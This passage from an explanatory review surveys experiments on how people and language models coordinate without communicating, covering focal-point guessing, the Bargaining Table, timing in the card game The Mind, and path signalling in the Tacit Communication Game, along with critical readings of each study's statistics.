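The standard prompts for guessing and coordinating described the model's partner as *another language model*, so the results do not by themselves show that the models misjudge people. Some models' output justified choosing the first option on the grounds that another language model would probably do the same. This reasonable strategy would have worked if every model had seen the list in the same order, but Aharon and colleagues shuffled the options, so the first option was not always the same one.

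One version of the prompt also advised choosing an option entirely different from the others. The models then almost always chose Ontario, the only place on the list outside the United States. Their index when coordinating was 2.86, close to the people's 2.88. The index measures agreement only within a group, so these similar scores don't show that models and people would match each other. For example, a model that chose Ontario would not match a person who chose Florida.

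Another version, the "culture" prompt, told the model that it was from Nottingham (or Amsterdam) and its partner was a person from the same city, and asked it to choose what such a person would like to do or have. This was the only advice that clearly helped the pooled models, which then matched or beat people in both cities. From the list of times, they almost always chose Saturday night, and they scored 4.74.

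The culture prompt changes the place, the partner and the advice together, so it's hard to tell which change helped. The models' scores for picking are also suspicious. People in Nottingham who could pick any time spread their choices over the whole list, but the models, told to pick as a person from Nottingham would, still chose Saturday night almost every time and scored 4.67. They seem to have played a typical resident, which is useful for matching people but doesn't accurately show what individuals want. On the list of places, the prompt didn't help.

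More reasoning didn't consistently help either. GPT-oss can use low, medium or high reasoning, and the higher levels sometimes made its scores worse. GPT-oss-120B, the larger of the two GPT-oss models, often wrote an elaborate argument and then took the first option anyway. With the culture prompt and high reasoning, it often chose 1978, the year Nottingham Forest won the English football league. It also chose red from a list of colors because that is the club's color.

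Written reasoning helped models a great deal in Ackerman's game about hidden objects. This may be because players can work out the answers from the rules and events. In a focal-point game, by contrast, a longer search mostly turns up more options that stand out, and the partner may have stopped searching long before.

### Putting models and people together

Even if models agree with one another, a person and a model may not choose alike. Aharon and colleagues tested this by mixing recorded human answers with those of GPT-oss-120B and comparing the mixed group's index with that of people alone. For coordination with the standard prompt, the mixed group's index was lower by 0.54 in Amsterdam and by 0.87 in Nottingham.

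The second figure understates how poorly GPT-oss-120B matched people in Nottingham. If the mix was even, about half of the pairs drawn from it consist of one person and one model, a quarter of two people and a quarter of two models. The pairs of people still score 2.18, and the pairs of models can hardly score below 1, the level of chance. For the whole group to score 2.18 − 0.87 = 1.31, the person–model pairs can then score at most about 1.03, which means that the model matched people about as often as a random choice would have, or less.

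With the culture prompt, the drop shrank to 0.09 in Amsterdam and 0.49 in Nottingham. The advice to choose something entirely different worsened the result in Nottingham, where the index fell by 1.04. A model that chooses Ontario more reliably is less likely to match someone who chooses Florida.

Models do better with people in the *Bargaining Table*, a game in which the players' interests partly conflict. Two players each have a square on a nine-by-nine board, which also holds several disks of different values. Without communicating, each player assigns every disk to one player or the other. If they agree on who gets a disk, that player receives its value. If they disagree, both lose 20% of its value.

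In one of the games, the blue player's square is on the left and the other player's is on the right. Two disks, worth 3 each, are closer to blue, and three, worth 3, 1 and 2, are closer to the other player. If both players assign every disk to the nearer square, each earns 6. If both claim everything, they disagree about all five disks and each loses 2.4. Any division that both players accept is an equilibrium, and with five disks there are 2⁵ = 32 of these. Many are lopsided, and one gives everything to a single player.

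Dor Mizrahi, Inon Zuckerman and Ilan Laufer had published the choices of 93 students in this game in 2020, together with results for some simple strategies. Aharon and colleagues let GPT-oss-120B play against the students' recorded choices. Here are the total payoffs over all the games when the first player was a student, the model or one of two fixed strategies, and the second player was always a student:

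| First player | First player earns | Second player earns | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 23.8 | 27.6 | 51.5 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 29.1 | 31.7 | 60.8 |
| Gives each disk to the nearer player | 31.7 | 33.9 | 65.6 |
| Claims every disk | 37.5 | −11.1 | 26.4 |

So the students did better with the model than with each other. Here, unlike in Nottingham, the model's choices fitted those of actual people. But the fixed rule of giving each disk to the nearer player, which doesn't model anyone, did even better. The board probably explains the difference, because everyone can see which square is nearer, while expecting a partner to choose Florida takes some knowledge of that partner.

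With the standard prompt, students also earned more on average when they played with the larger model (32.0 with GPT-oss-120B and 18.8 with GPT-oss-20B). Longer reasoning again made no reliable difference. The students had made their choices years earlier and could not react to the model, so the game tests whether the model's choices fit people's, not whether the two could adjust to each other.

### Shared habits

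Models may match people's choices because they model people's minds, or because they have absorbed the same habits from human writing. People rely on habits too. The students who chose the clock at Grand Central needed only the experience of having met people there, not deep insight into anyone's mind. But people also have a sense of which habits their partner shares. Someone whose favorite time is Sunday night will still choose Saturday night to match a stranger, which is why the human index rises so much from picking to coordinating.

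The models' index barely rises, which is the best evidence that much of their agreement comes from habit. The culture prompt is evidence against this, since a model given a new description of its partner does change its answers, in some cases to the ones people give. A cleaner test would keep the wording the same and change only the partner, say from a student in Nottingham to a retired farmer in Ontario or another copy of the model. A model that considers its partner should change its answer where the two partners differ, and only there.

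Two copies of one model can match simply because they are copies, which can inflate scores in self-play tests. Models from different companies may also be more alike than they appear. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Their coordination rates all lay between 0.62 and 0.85, while their cooperation rates, in games where a player can gain by letting the other down, ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%. Affonso suggests that the models coordinate similarly because they learned from similar formal and logical material. However, the models played several rounds and saw what had happened before, so they could also have settled into a convention.

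The reason two agents agree matters for mutual understanding, though not for someone who only needs them to turn up at the same place. A model could reach mutual understanding with its own copies if it chose an option *because* it expected a copy to choose it, and some of the explanations for taking the first option look like an attempt at this.

One way to tell the difference would be to reward the players for choosing *different* options. Two people who wanted to avoid each other in New York would stay away from the clock at noon. If two models still chose it, their earlier agreement was probably a habit.

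## Silence as a signal: the card game The Mind

In *The Mind*, a 2018 card game by Wolfgang Warsch, players learn about each other during play, mostly by noticing that the other player hasn't acted yet. Two strangers trying to meet in New York, by contrast, learn nothing about each other until both have chosen a place.

The deck has cards numbered 1 to 100. All players get the same number of cards and keep them hidden. Together they have to play all their cards in ascending order, without talking, gesturing or signalling in any other way. There are no turns, so anyone who thinks they hold the lowest remaining card plays it.

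Suppose Ana and Ben have one card each, the last card on the pile is 20, and Ana holds 40. If Ben had 22, he would probably have played it by now. The longer he waits, the more likely his card is higher than hers, and at some point she should play. She can learn from his silence only because he shares her goal and is watching the same pile.

Yang, Gudavalli and Hu (2026), in *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI*, used a two-player version of the game to study how people and language models handle this kind of information. Their version has ten levels. Each player gets one card on level 1, two on level 2 and so on, for a total of 110 cards across both players. Playing a card while the partner still holds a lower one counts as an error, and the program then plays the lower cards automatically.

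### Two ways to wait

The simplest strategy is to wait in proportion to the gap between one's own lowest card and the last card played. If *a* is the player's lowest card, *c* the last card on the pile and τ the *tempo*, in seconds per unit, then this *linear* player plays after

t = τ × (a − c)

With a tempo of 0.5, Ana waits 0.5 × (40 − 20) = 10 seconds. If Ben uses the same rule and tempo and both keep perfect time, they will never make a mistake. But Ana learns nothing from Ben's silence while she waits. She would also wait 10 seconds if he had nine cards left instead of one, although he would then be much more likely to hold a card below 40.

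The *Bayesian* player starts from the cards the partner could have. Ben's card must be above 20, because any lower card would already be on the pile, and it can't be Ana's 40. That leaves 79 possibilities, of which 60 are higher than 40, so Ana's starting confidence that her card is the lowest is 60/79, or about 0.76. If Ben held two cards, her confidence would be about 0.57, since both would have to be above 40.

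She then needs an assumption about how long Ben would wait with each card. In the version that Yang and colleagues used, the probability that a partner whose lowest card is *k* is still waiting after *t* seconds is

P(still waiting at t | k) = exp(−[t / (τ × (k − c))]^γ)

The number γ, or *shape*, sets how the urge to play changes with time. When γ is above 1, a partner who hasn't played yet becomes more and more likely to play in the next moment, which is meant to capture impatience. With a tempo of 0.5 and a shape of 2, the probability that Ben is still waiting after three seconds is 0.24 if he holds 25, 0.70 if he holds 30 and 0.99 if he holds 80.

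Using Bayes' rule, Ana multiplies each card's starting probability by the probability that Ben would have stayed silent this long if he held it. She plays as soon as her confidence that Ben's card is higher than hers reaches a threshold θ, here 0.85. After 3.15 seconds, the probabilities of silence add up to about 10.3 for the 19 cards below 40 and about 58.6 for the 60 cards above it. Her confidence is then 58.6 / (58.6 + 10.3), just over 0.85, so she plays in less than a third of the linear player's time.

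If her card were 30 instead of 40, she would start with a confidence of 70/79, or 0.89, and wouldn't wait at all.

Playing this quickly can cause errors. If Ben is a linear player with the same tempo and holds any card from 27 to 39, Ana will play her 40 too early, while he is still waiting. A higher threshold would make such errors rarer but slow the game.

The Bayesian player's model of its partner is also rather simple. In it, the partner waits in proportion to the gap, with some randomness, but draws no conclusions from silence. If Ana knew that Ben followed the same Bayesian rule, she could do better. With one card each, Ben would immediately play anything up to 32. A moment's silence would therefore rule out every card from 21 to 32. Ben's card could then be any of 7 lower than Ana's or 60 higher, so she could play almost at once. Yang and colleagues leave reasoning about such a partner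 to future work.

### Learning a partner's tempo

Both strategies depend on the tempo, and two people who have never played together have no reason to start with the same one. *Tempo calibration* is a way of learning it during play. Each new card gives an observed tempo, which is the waiting time divided by the gap. A calibrating player then moves part of the way towards it:

new tempo = (1 − η) × old tempo + η × observed tempo

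The number η sets how much weight the latest card gets. Suppose Ben, a calibrating linear player with a tempo of 0.5 and η = 0.3, sees the Bayesian Ana play 40 after 3.15 seconds. The observed tempo is 3.15/20, or about 0.16 seconds per unit, so Ben's tempo falls to 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.16, or about 0.40, and he will wait less from now on.

Calibration makes Ben adapt to Ana, but only in a limited way. He treats her as someone who counts fast, but she plays early for reasons that depend on the cards, so his new tempo will fit her next play only roughly.

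### People, language models and scripted partners

Yang and colleagues paired each participant with one of five scripted partners instead of another person. They wanted to know which strategy a participant was using and whether it changed, which is hard to work out when the partner's strategy is unknown and may also be changing. Four of the partners were linear or Bayesian players, each with or without calibration. The fifth played at random, using a virtual coin toss every second to decide whether to play. The scripted partners started with the settings from the examples above.

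The 150 human participants each played one full game in a web browser, 30 with each kind of partner, and could earn a bonus for speed and accuracy. Three *computer-use agents*, language models that see a screen through screenshots and operate it with mouse and keyboard, played through the same interface. They were built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Luna and on Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, and each played ten games with each kind of partner.

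The same three models and seven smaller or older ones also played in text. In the standard version, each prompt stated how many seconds the model had been waiting and gave it the choice to wait one more second or play. No real time needed to pass between prompts.

People, computer-use agents and text models generally got their best combination of speed and success with Bayesian partners. Yang and colleagues suggest that people and models may expect others to behave in a Bayesian way. The Bayesian script may also simply play better, since it accounts for the number of remaining cards and doesn't wait through long silences.

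The best text models matched human success rates, and some of their games were faster and more accurate than the most efficient human games. Their speed should be compared with some caution, because a text model has no time limit on its thinking between two simulated seconds. The computer-use agents, which had to play in real time, also reached human success rates but took much longer to finish.

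Part of the delay presumably comes from taking screenshots and deciding what to do. Yang and colleagues argue that this can't be the whole explanation, because with certain partners the agents hesitated about as long as people did. They suspect that the agents trade speed for accuracy. Slowness is a problem in The Mind because a partner who reads silence will take a slow response as a sign of a high card.

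### Do people really calculate?

Yang and colleagues fitted six models to every game to find out which strategy each player was using. Four were the linear and Bayesian strategies with and without calibration, one was random, and one assumed that a player waits about the same time whatever the cards are. The researchers chose the best model using a standard score that rewards a close fit and penalizes each adjustable parameter.

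The strategy that best fitted people's play depended on their partner. It was constant waiting with random partners and with linear partners that didn't calibrate, and a Bayesian strategy with the other three kinds of partner. The language models mostly kept to one strategy whoever they played with. This was usually Bayesian for the larger models and random for the smaller ones, though the linear strategy best fitted Llama 70B and constant waiting best fitted the computer-use version of GPT-5.6 Luna.

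With a stricter penalty for complexity, the best-fitting model was of the same type in 80.3% of the games and tended to be simpler in the rest. A more important reason for caution about the Bayesian wins is that the Bayesian strategy, unlike the linear one, both learns from silence and considers how many cards the partner has left. A player who holds back when the partner has a large hand would look more Bayesian than linear, even without learning from silence. Fitting a seventh model that uses the number of cards but ignores silence would help separate the two effects.

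When asked about their strategy afterwards, 35 of the 150 participants said they waited longer with higher cards, 33 mentioned their partner's timing and 10 mentioned counting. Most of the others gave no useful description or said they went by feeling. These answers are weak evidence because people are often poor at explaining how they decide, but waiting longer with higher cards fits the linear strategy at least as well as the Bayesian one.

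An earlier and much smaller experiment also points towards the linear strategy. For *Time Perception in the game "The Mind"*, a bachelor's thesis at the University of Groningen, Theuwissen had volunteers play five short games against a computer. Among the 16 people analyzed, waiting time grew by about one second per unit of gap, with no sign of a curve. Theuwissen excluded one other participant, who had calculated probabilities from the number of cards left, because the thesis was testing a model of the linear strategy. Everyone started each game with three cards, so the number of cards varied much less than in the experiment by Yang and colleagues, which would hide part of the difference between the two strategies.

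A purely linear player also needs a very good sense of time. With 20 on the pile and a tempo of 0.5, the owner of 70 should play after 25 seconds and the owner of 72 after 26. In *The Illusion of Seconds*, another Groningen bachelor's thesis, Mariasz (2023) asked 23 players after each card how long they had waited. The fitted line implies typical errors of about 1.2 seconds when the gap was 10 and about 4 seconds when it was 40. People who wait in strict proportion to the gap will therefore often play high cards in the wrong order when the cards are close together. A Bayesian player waits less when the gap is large, so there is less time to misjudge, but two players with neighboring cards can still easily collide.

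Outside card games, people can also learn from how long others take to decide. Bavard, Stuchlý and colleagues (2024), in *Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone*, first recorded 16 people, the "dictators", choosing between two ways to split points between themselves and someone else. Dictators took longest when both options were about equally far from the split they liked best. A slow decision therefore suggests that the dictator's ideal split lies roughly midway between the options. A fast decision means one option was clearly better, but the time alone doesn't show which one.

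Then 46 observers watched 12 decisions by each dictator and estimated that dictator's ideal split. They saw the choices, the decision times, both or neither. Here is how closely their final estimates followed the dictators' true preferences, where 1 would be a perfect correlation:

| What the observers saw | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.13 |
| Decision times only | 0.41 |
| Choices only | 0.84 |
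| Both | 0.84 |

People can tell generous from selfish dictators by speed alone, but much less well than by choices, and adding the times to the choices didn't help. The 0.13 could easily be chance. Bavard and colleagues calculated what an ideal Bayesian observer would have concluded. People came close to it when they saw the choices but fell well short when they saw only the times. A simpler learning rule described them better. It sorts decisions into slow and fast, and after a slow one it moves the estimate towards the midpoint of the two options.

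The Bayesian account may have described people best in The Mind but not in the dictator experiment because the second task is harder. A player of The Mind knows the deck and only has to guess how waiting relates to a card number. The ideal observer of the dictators needs a full model of how a person reaches a decision, with five unknown quantities to update after every observation. The two studies also compared the Bayesian account with different alternatives. In The Mind, these were linear, constant and random waiting, none of which involves inferring anything about the partner's card from silence. A rule of thumb for making such inferences, similar to the one that described people best in the dictator experiment, might do at least as well as the Bayesian account.

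The dictators weren't trying to be understood, and nothing depended on whether the observers got it right. In The Mind, by contrast, a player's timing affects what the partner does next. One participant reported pausing between cards to get the partner to slow down. This can work with a calibrating partner, which slows down when the player waits longer, but not with the other partners.

### Counting seconds or counting questions

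A text model has no clock of its own, so Yang and colleagues also tested how much its behavior depends on the way the prompt presents time. They asked the models for a decision after every second, half second or quarter second, or had them name a waiting time. Two other versions of the prompt didn't mention time; one listed the model's earlier decisions to wait, and the other counted them.

Only the actual waiting time matters to a partner, so a model that understands the game should wait about equally long in all the versions that mention seconds. Many models didn't, and seemed to respond partly to how many times they had been asked. For example, a hypothetical model that always plays at the tenth question would wait about 10 seconds when the questions come every second, but only 2.5 when they come every quarter second. Larger models' waiting times were more consistent. But GPT-5.6 Luna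 took about as long in the versions without time units as in some of those with them, so it may have been working with the numbers without treating them as time. GPT-6 Astra, the newest OpenAI model in the study, played only the one-second version because of the cost, so its consistency is unknown.

People who count silently also turn time into numbers, but they usually try to count steadily, and two people who have learned to count seconds will count at roughly the same pace. Whoever writes the program that prompts a text model sets the pace of the model's count.

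### Do the models adapt to their partners?

Yang and colleagues' main contrast is that people adapt to their partners over the course of a game, while the models don't do so efficiently. People's success rates rose with all five kinds of partner, but no model improved with all five. People's clearest rise came with the linear partner that didn't calibrate. With the Bayesian partner that didn't calibrate, people also tended to become faster, though this trend could be chance (p = 0.08). Most models whose success rates rose also became slower, and most that became faster succeeded less often. The computer-use version of GPT-5.6 Luna improved on both measures, but by so little that it could easily be chance.

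But success rose with the random partner too, whose timing is unrelated to its cards, so some of the human improvement can't come from adapting to the partner's strategy. People were presumably also getting used to the game and the interface.

When a calibrating partner is involved, the pair can improve because the *partner* has adapted. Yang and colleagues therefore counted how often each player was the one who played too early, and compared the first third of that player's cards with the last third. These are the percentages of errors with calibrating partners:

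| Player | Partner | First third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Linear | 18.8 | 12.6 |
| People | Bayesian | 14.6 | 10.7 |
| GPT-6 | Linear | 9.5 | 9.4 |
| GPT-6 | Bayesian | 10.0 | 7.2 |

In the human games, the partners' own error rates changed by less than 1.5 points, so the people themselves got better. Both of their improvements are statistically significant. With linear partners, people's errors fell by a third while GPT-6's stayed the same.

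With Bayesian partners, the difference in improvement mostly disappears: people's errors fell by 27% and GPT-6's by 28%. The human result rests on 30 games and GPT-6's on only 10, and Yang and colleagues report no significance test for GPT-6. A third of a player's cards is about 18, so GPT-6's improvement amounts to roughly five fewer errors across ten games. That is too little to show that GPT-6 adapts or to support a firm claim that it doesn't. GPT-6 also had less room to improve, because it made fewer errors at the start than people did at the end.

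The text models may have adapted so little simply because their prompts included only the five most recent plays. By level 9, a person could draw on a feeling for the partner built up over more than 70 cards, while a text model given only that prompt had little more information about its partner than on level 3. The computer-use agents are the fairer test of adaptation because they played through the same screens as people did. They showed no clear adaptation either, though again with only ten games per partner.

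Switching the partner halfway through the game would be a more telling test. A player who has learned the partner's timing should make more errors right after the switch, then fewer as the new partner becomes familiar. The same test would work for two people playing together, who could each be adjusting to the other at the same time.

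## Movement as a message: the Tacit Communication Game

A player of The Mind reveals something about her cards by waiting. In the *Tacit Communication Game*, one player has to tell the other something specific, and she can do it only by moving a token around a board. *Exploring the cognitive infrastructure of communication* (De Ruiter, Noordzij and colleagues, 2010) introduced the game to study how people communicate without a shared code such as a language. The players were very good at it, especially when the senders got feedback from the receivers.

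In the version of the game that Buidze, Sommer and colleagues (2025) used in *Expectation violations signal goals in novel human communication*, a sender and a receiver start on the same square of a four-by-four board. Each has a goal square. The sender sees both goals, but the receiver sees only the sender's. The sender moves her token one square at a time, horizontally or vertically, and has to finish on her own goal. The receiver watches her path and then moves to the square he thinks is his goal. If he is right, each of them earns ten points minus the number of steps she took.

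Both players see the path as a replay in which every step lasts 1.2 seconds, so the sender can't mark a square by pausing on it and has to convey the whole message through the route.

### One trial, three messages

The columns here are labelled a to d from left to right, and the rows 1 to 4 from bottom to top. If both players start on b2, with her goal at c1 and his at c3, she could reach her own goal in two steps. But no two-step route to it passes through c3, so she has to take a longer one.

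Buidze and colleagues found three common kinds of message. The table shows what each could look like on this board, how often senders used it and how often the receiver then found his goal. Where there are two figures, the first comes from a sample of 29 pairs of players and the second from a sample of 31.

| Message | Example | Share of messages | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter-exit | b2–c2–c3–c2–c1 | 64%, 55% | 87%, 88% |
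| Wiggly | b2–c2–c3–c2–c3–c2–c1 | 21%, 27% | 63%, 76% |
| Pass-by | b2–b3–c3–c2–c1 | 15%, 18% | 42%, 29% |

In an enter-exit message, the sender steps into the receiver's goal and straight back out. In a wiggly message, she goes back and forth between his goal and a neighboring square, which here loses her two extra points. In a pass-by message, she goes through his goal without turning back.

Together, these figures imply that receivers found their goal about three quarters of the time. A random guess among the 14 squares that were neither the start nor the sender's goal would be right about 7% of the time. Each pair played 120 trials and had no practice rounds.

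The success rates reflect how easy the trials were as well as how clear each message was. Senders mostly used enter-exit when the receiver's goal lay off the sender's direct route, as in the example. These trials are easier for the receiver because any detour is a clue. When the receiver's goal lay on the direct route, senders used more wiggly and pass-by messages. Correcting for this is difficult because the paper reverses the shares of the two kinds of trial between its methods and results sections.

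### Imagining how the receiver will read the path

One possible explanation is that the sender puts herself in the receiver's place. Buidze, Yao and Gläscher (2025), in *Expectation violations as an effective alternative to complex mentalizing in novel communication*, programmed three senders that do this to different depths.

At *level 0*, the sender doesn't consider the receiver. She picks at random between the two shortest paths that go through c3 and end on c1, which are the enter-exit and pass-by paths in the table. A level-0 receiver assumes only that his goal is somewhere between the two ends of her path, and he also picks at random. After the enter-exit path he chooses between c2 and c3, so he is right half the time. After the pass-by path he chooses between b3, c3 and c2, so he is right a third of the time.

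At *level 1*, the sender foresees this and chooses enter-exit because it covers as few different squares as possible. A level-1 receiver assumes that she wants to save steps and asks why she didn't take a shorter route. The shorter route b2–c2–c1 also passes through c2, so only c3 is left to explain. After the pass-by path, the same reasoning would have left both b3 and c3.

At *level 2*, the sender foresees that reasoning too. She looks for a path on which a direct route would explain every square except his goal. On this board that path is again enter-exit, so level-1 and level-2 senders choose the same message. But when his goal lies on her direct route, a level-1 sender tends to wiggle over that square, while a level-2 sender leaves the route to step into his goal from the side and out again.

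### Breaking an expectation

The rival explanation, which Buidze, Sommer and colleagues call the *Surprise model*, starts from the fact that almost everyone expects a moving thing to keep its direction unless something makes it turn. A sender can draw attention to a place by breaking this expectation there, without simulating the receiver.

Suppose she has just moved right from b2 to c2. The model gives each possible next step a probability based on its direction. With round numbers close to the averages that fitted people's play, going straight on gets 0.6, turning left or right gets 0.15 each, and going back gets 0.1. Observers also expect her to head for her own goal, so the model multiplies each number by a second one, which is 1 at her goal and here halves with every step away from it. It then scales the results so that they add up to 1. If the final probability of a step is *p*, its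 surprise is

surprise = −log₂ p

A step with probability 1/2 has a surprise of 1, and one with probability 1/8 has a surprise of 3.

The model multiplies the surprise of each step by the points the pair would have left if the sender then took the shortest route through his goal to hers, because choosing by surprise alone would make the token wander around the board.

| Next step from c2 | Probability | Surprise | Points left | Surprise × points |
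|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to c3 (his goal) | 0.10 | 3.3 | 6 | 19.6 |
| Back to b2 | 0.07 | 3.9 | 4 | 15.4 |
| Straight on to d2 | 0.41 | 1.3 | 4 | 5.1 |
| Down to c1 (her goal) | 0.41 | 1.3 | 4 | 5.1 |

Going back would be the most surprising step, but it wastes two points, so the model chooses the step up to c3. (The full model also plans several steps ahead and chooses with some randomness.) Once the token is on c3, the model enters a second phase, in which it ignores surprise and takes the shortest route to her own goal. That route leads back through c2, which produces an enter-exit message.

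The example also shows how much the designers put in by hand. The points already pull the token towards the receiver's goal, and the switch between the two phases happens exactly there. The designers built in the rule that a sender should be surprising on the way to that goal and predictable afterwards, so the model doesn't discover it.

The Surprise model gave the best fit for about 80% of the senders in both samples. However, Buidze and colleagues formally compared it only with two reduced versions of itself, one without the expectation about direction and one without the expectation about her goal. They also simulated messages from an earlier model that reasons about the receiver, and these looked unlike people's messages, but they could not fit that model to individual senders.

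During the replay, receivers in the second sample had larger pupil responses at steps that the model rated as more surprising, and their brain activity also followed the surprise values. So receivers seem to notice the more surprising steps. It is unclear whether they find their goal because of the surprise, since the surprising steps are usually also the informative ones.

### Which sender do people understand best?

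In the second study, by Buidze, Yao and Gläscher, 40 people played as receivers with all four simulated senders, for 30 trials each. In 20 of the 30 trials, the receiver's goal lay on the sender's direct route, which is the harder case.

| Simulated sender | Receivers correct | Average reaction time | Typical messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | under 67% | 2.96 s | 87% pass-by |
| Level 1 | under 67% | 4.30 s | 46% wiggly, many enter-exit |
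| Level 2 | 78% | 1.83 s | 83% enter-exit |
| Surprise model | 67% | 2.26 s | 66% wiggly, 33% enter-exit |

People understood the Surprise model significantly better than levels 0 and 1. Buidze, Yao and Gläscher also conclude that it was about as effective as level 2, which is generous given that level 2 was 11 points ahead. They report only that *p* was above 0.001 for this comparison, so the difference may well have been significant at their threshold of 0.05. Their Bayesian test gave a probability of 0.39 to the hypothesis that the two are equally good and 0.61 to the alternative, which allows them to differ. This is weak evidence of a difference.

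Their second claim, that the Surprise model's messages are the most like people's, doesn't match the percentages. People mostly used enter-exit and wiggled about a quarter of the time, whereas the Surprise model wiggled two thirds of the time and hardly ever just passed by. Around two fifths of its messages would have to change type to match the human mix, compared with roughly a quarter of the level-2 sender's. This comparison is rough because the people may have faced a different mix of trials. The simulations also used group averages, and Buidze, Yao and Gläscher report that the model comes closer to people's messages when its settings are fitted to individual senders.

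A more modest conclusion still holds, which is that a sender can do fairly well with strangers by relying on a single fixed assumption about what anybody would expect, without working out what this particular receiver is thinking. Buidze, Yao and Gläscher acknowledge that this is still an assumption about the receiver's mind, but it is the same for everyone and never needs updating.

The model also describes only the sender. A receiver who notices an odd movement still has to work out which square it refers to. When a token goes c2–c3–c2–c3, both squares look equally important, which may be one reason wiggly messages fail more often than enter-exit ones.

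### Adjusting the message to the person

If senders used a fixed rule, they would send the same message no matter who was watching or what the receiver had just got wrong. Researchers use the term *recipient design* for fitting a message to a particular receiver.

In *Recipient design in human communication*, Blokpoel, van Kesteren and colleagues (2012) looked for recipient design in how senders responded to mistakes. They analyzed 23 pairs playing an older version of the game, with a three-by-three board and circular, rectangular and triangular tokens. The receiver had to get both the location and the orientation of his token right. Senders could pause in this version, and most marked the location by staying longer on it. Many showed the orientation by wiggling between that square and a neighboring one.

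After a receiver had put his token in the wrong place but turned it the right way, senders paused about 12% longer on the goal, relative to the other squares. When the receiver had got both location and orientation wrong, senders didn't reliably pause longer. They wiggled faster instead, spending about 9% less time on the neighboring square. A simple rule of pausing longer whenever the location was wrong could explain the first result, but not the second.

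Blokpoel and colleagues found a good reason for this. Receivers who made the double mistake had typically confused the two ends of the wiggle. A receiver who takes the neighboring square for his goal will also see the wiggle as pointing the opposite way, so both mistakes come from one misunderstanding. If the sender hurries through the neighboring square, the receiver is less likely to repeat it. The senders seem to have understood *why* the receiver went wrong, which the simple rule can't model.

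The explanation is neat, but the statistical evidence for it is weak. Blokpoel and colleagues ran six tests, on between 19 and 69 trials each. Two were significant, with *p*-values of about 0.03 and 0.04, but neither would remain significant after a standard correction for six tests. The researchers also didn't directly test whether senders' pauses changed more after one kind of mistake than after the other.

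There is firmer evidence that senders adjust to what they believe about a partner. In *Recipient design in tacit communication* (2009), Newman-Norlund and colleagues told people they were playing with a child or an adult, though the same experimenter played both parts. People took longer over the communicative parts of their movement when they believed their partner was a child.

Koch, Tyborowska and colleagues (2024) repeated this with 95 seventeen-year-olds in *Integrating stereotypes and factual evidence in interpersonal communication*. Each moved a bird around a board to show a partner where an acorn was hidden, and the partner then sent a squirrel to fetch it. The acorn could be in any of 13 places, several of which could share a square, so participants often couldn't show the location just by stopping the bird there. The partners still found the acorn 89.8% of the time. The supposed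 child and the supposed adult alternated in blocks of five trials, and one experimenter again played both without knowing which role applied.

The teenagers stayed on the acorn's square 32 milliseconds longer for the "child". The extra time was clearest early in the game and faded as it became apparent that both partners understood equally well. Such a small difference is very unlikely to have helped anyone find the acorn, but it shows that senders started with a belief about their partner and gave it up as evidence came in. The Surprise model includes neither the belief nor its revision.

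The experiments on surprise could not have found adjustments like these, because all the adjustments in the older versions of the game were in timing, and Buidze and colleagues replayed every step at the same speed. The two sets of results are therefore compatible. People may choose the basic shape of a message by a rule that works for anyone, then adjust the details to their partner. People who move real objects together also exaggerate parts of a movement to make it easier to read.

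### Where the meaning comes from

In the study by Blokpoel and colleagues, most pairs who wiggled used the direction of the wiggle to show where the token should point. A few used the number of wiggles to show how many times the receiver should rotate his token. A newcomer who saw two wiggles could not tell which was meant, however surprising the movement was, because the pair's understanding came from what they had already done together.

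Arjen Stolk, Lennart Verhagen and Ivan Toni (2016) built a general account called *conceptual alignment* on observations like this one. They argue that two people understand each other when they come to think about the situation the same way, and that they keep adjusting this shared view as they interact. A signal gets its meaning from the shared view and may mean nothing outside it. In an earlier brain-imaging study of the game, Stolk and colleagues found that activity in two players' right temporal lobes became synchronized as they established new signals. This happened only between people who had played together, and it didn't follow the timing of individual signals. The finding fits the idea that a shared view lasts from one message to the next, although synchronized activity doesn't show what the players were thinking.

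A shared history isn't always necessary, though. In *Instantaneous Conventions*, Misyak, Noguchi and Chater (2016) had 22 students play a game with three boxes, each containing a banana or a scorpion. The sender could see inside the boxes and mark them with tokens. The receiver couldn't see inside and needed one axe to open each box. Both wanted to find as many bananas as possible, and everyone got a new anonymous partner on every trial.

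With two bananas and two tokens, senders marked both bananas 98% of the time. With two bananas but only one token, they marked the scorpion 91% of the time. The token now meant "not this one", and receivers generally understood this. Marking the scorpion was the most common choice even the first time the situation came up.

This works only if both players know that there are two bananas. Normally they did, because shadows on the ground showed how many bananas and scorpions there were. On some trials, the sender could see that a wall hid the shadows from the receiver. The receiver then couldn't tell whether an unmarked box was safe, and senders marked the scorpion only 48% of the time. They marked it 32% of the time when the shadows were visible but the receiver had only one axe. He could then open just one box, so marking a banana was enough.

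Misyak and colleagues call this *joint inference*, in which both players work out which use of the signal makes most sense given what they both know, and each counts on the other to do the same. It resembles team reasoning in focal-point games. Surprise alone can't explain it, since a token on a box is no more unexpected when it means "scorpion" than when it means "banana". Not everyone managed this when the wall was up, and nearly half of those messages still marked the scorpion, as if the receiver could see what the sender saw.

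### Artificial players

The simulated senders of Buidze, Yao and Gläscher are also artificial agents, and they had to communicate with real people. Most other work of this kind pairs programs with programs. Kahl and Kopp (2015), in *Modeling a social brain for interactive agents*, had two simulated characters communicate by drawing shapes in the air, with some random error added to each movement. In the simpler version, each character tracked its own beliefs and its partner's. In the other version, the characters also tracked what they had in common, so the receiver could nod, shake its head or repeat the gesture until both believed they agreed.

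The second version led to more reliable understanding. But the simpler characters stopped after a single gesture, while the others could continue for 20 seconds or more, so part of the benefit must come from the chance to correct mistakes. Both characters also ran the same program with the same settings, so this was self-play.

There seems to be no published test of a language model on the Tacit Communication Game or on the box task of Misyak and colleagues. Either would be easy to present as text, with a path written as a list of squares. A good score on the original tasks would be hard to interpret, because the model's training data may include the papers that describe the winning messages.

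The nearest tests describe behavior in words. *Unveiling the Limits of Large Language Models in Inferring Pragmatic Meaning* (2026) gave models written conversations in which one person responds only with silence, a facial expression or some other non-verbal behavior, and asked them to choose the best interpretation. The models had trouble with this. But silence and facial expressions have familiar meanings that a model can learn from text, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that it could interpret a signal somebody had just invented.

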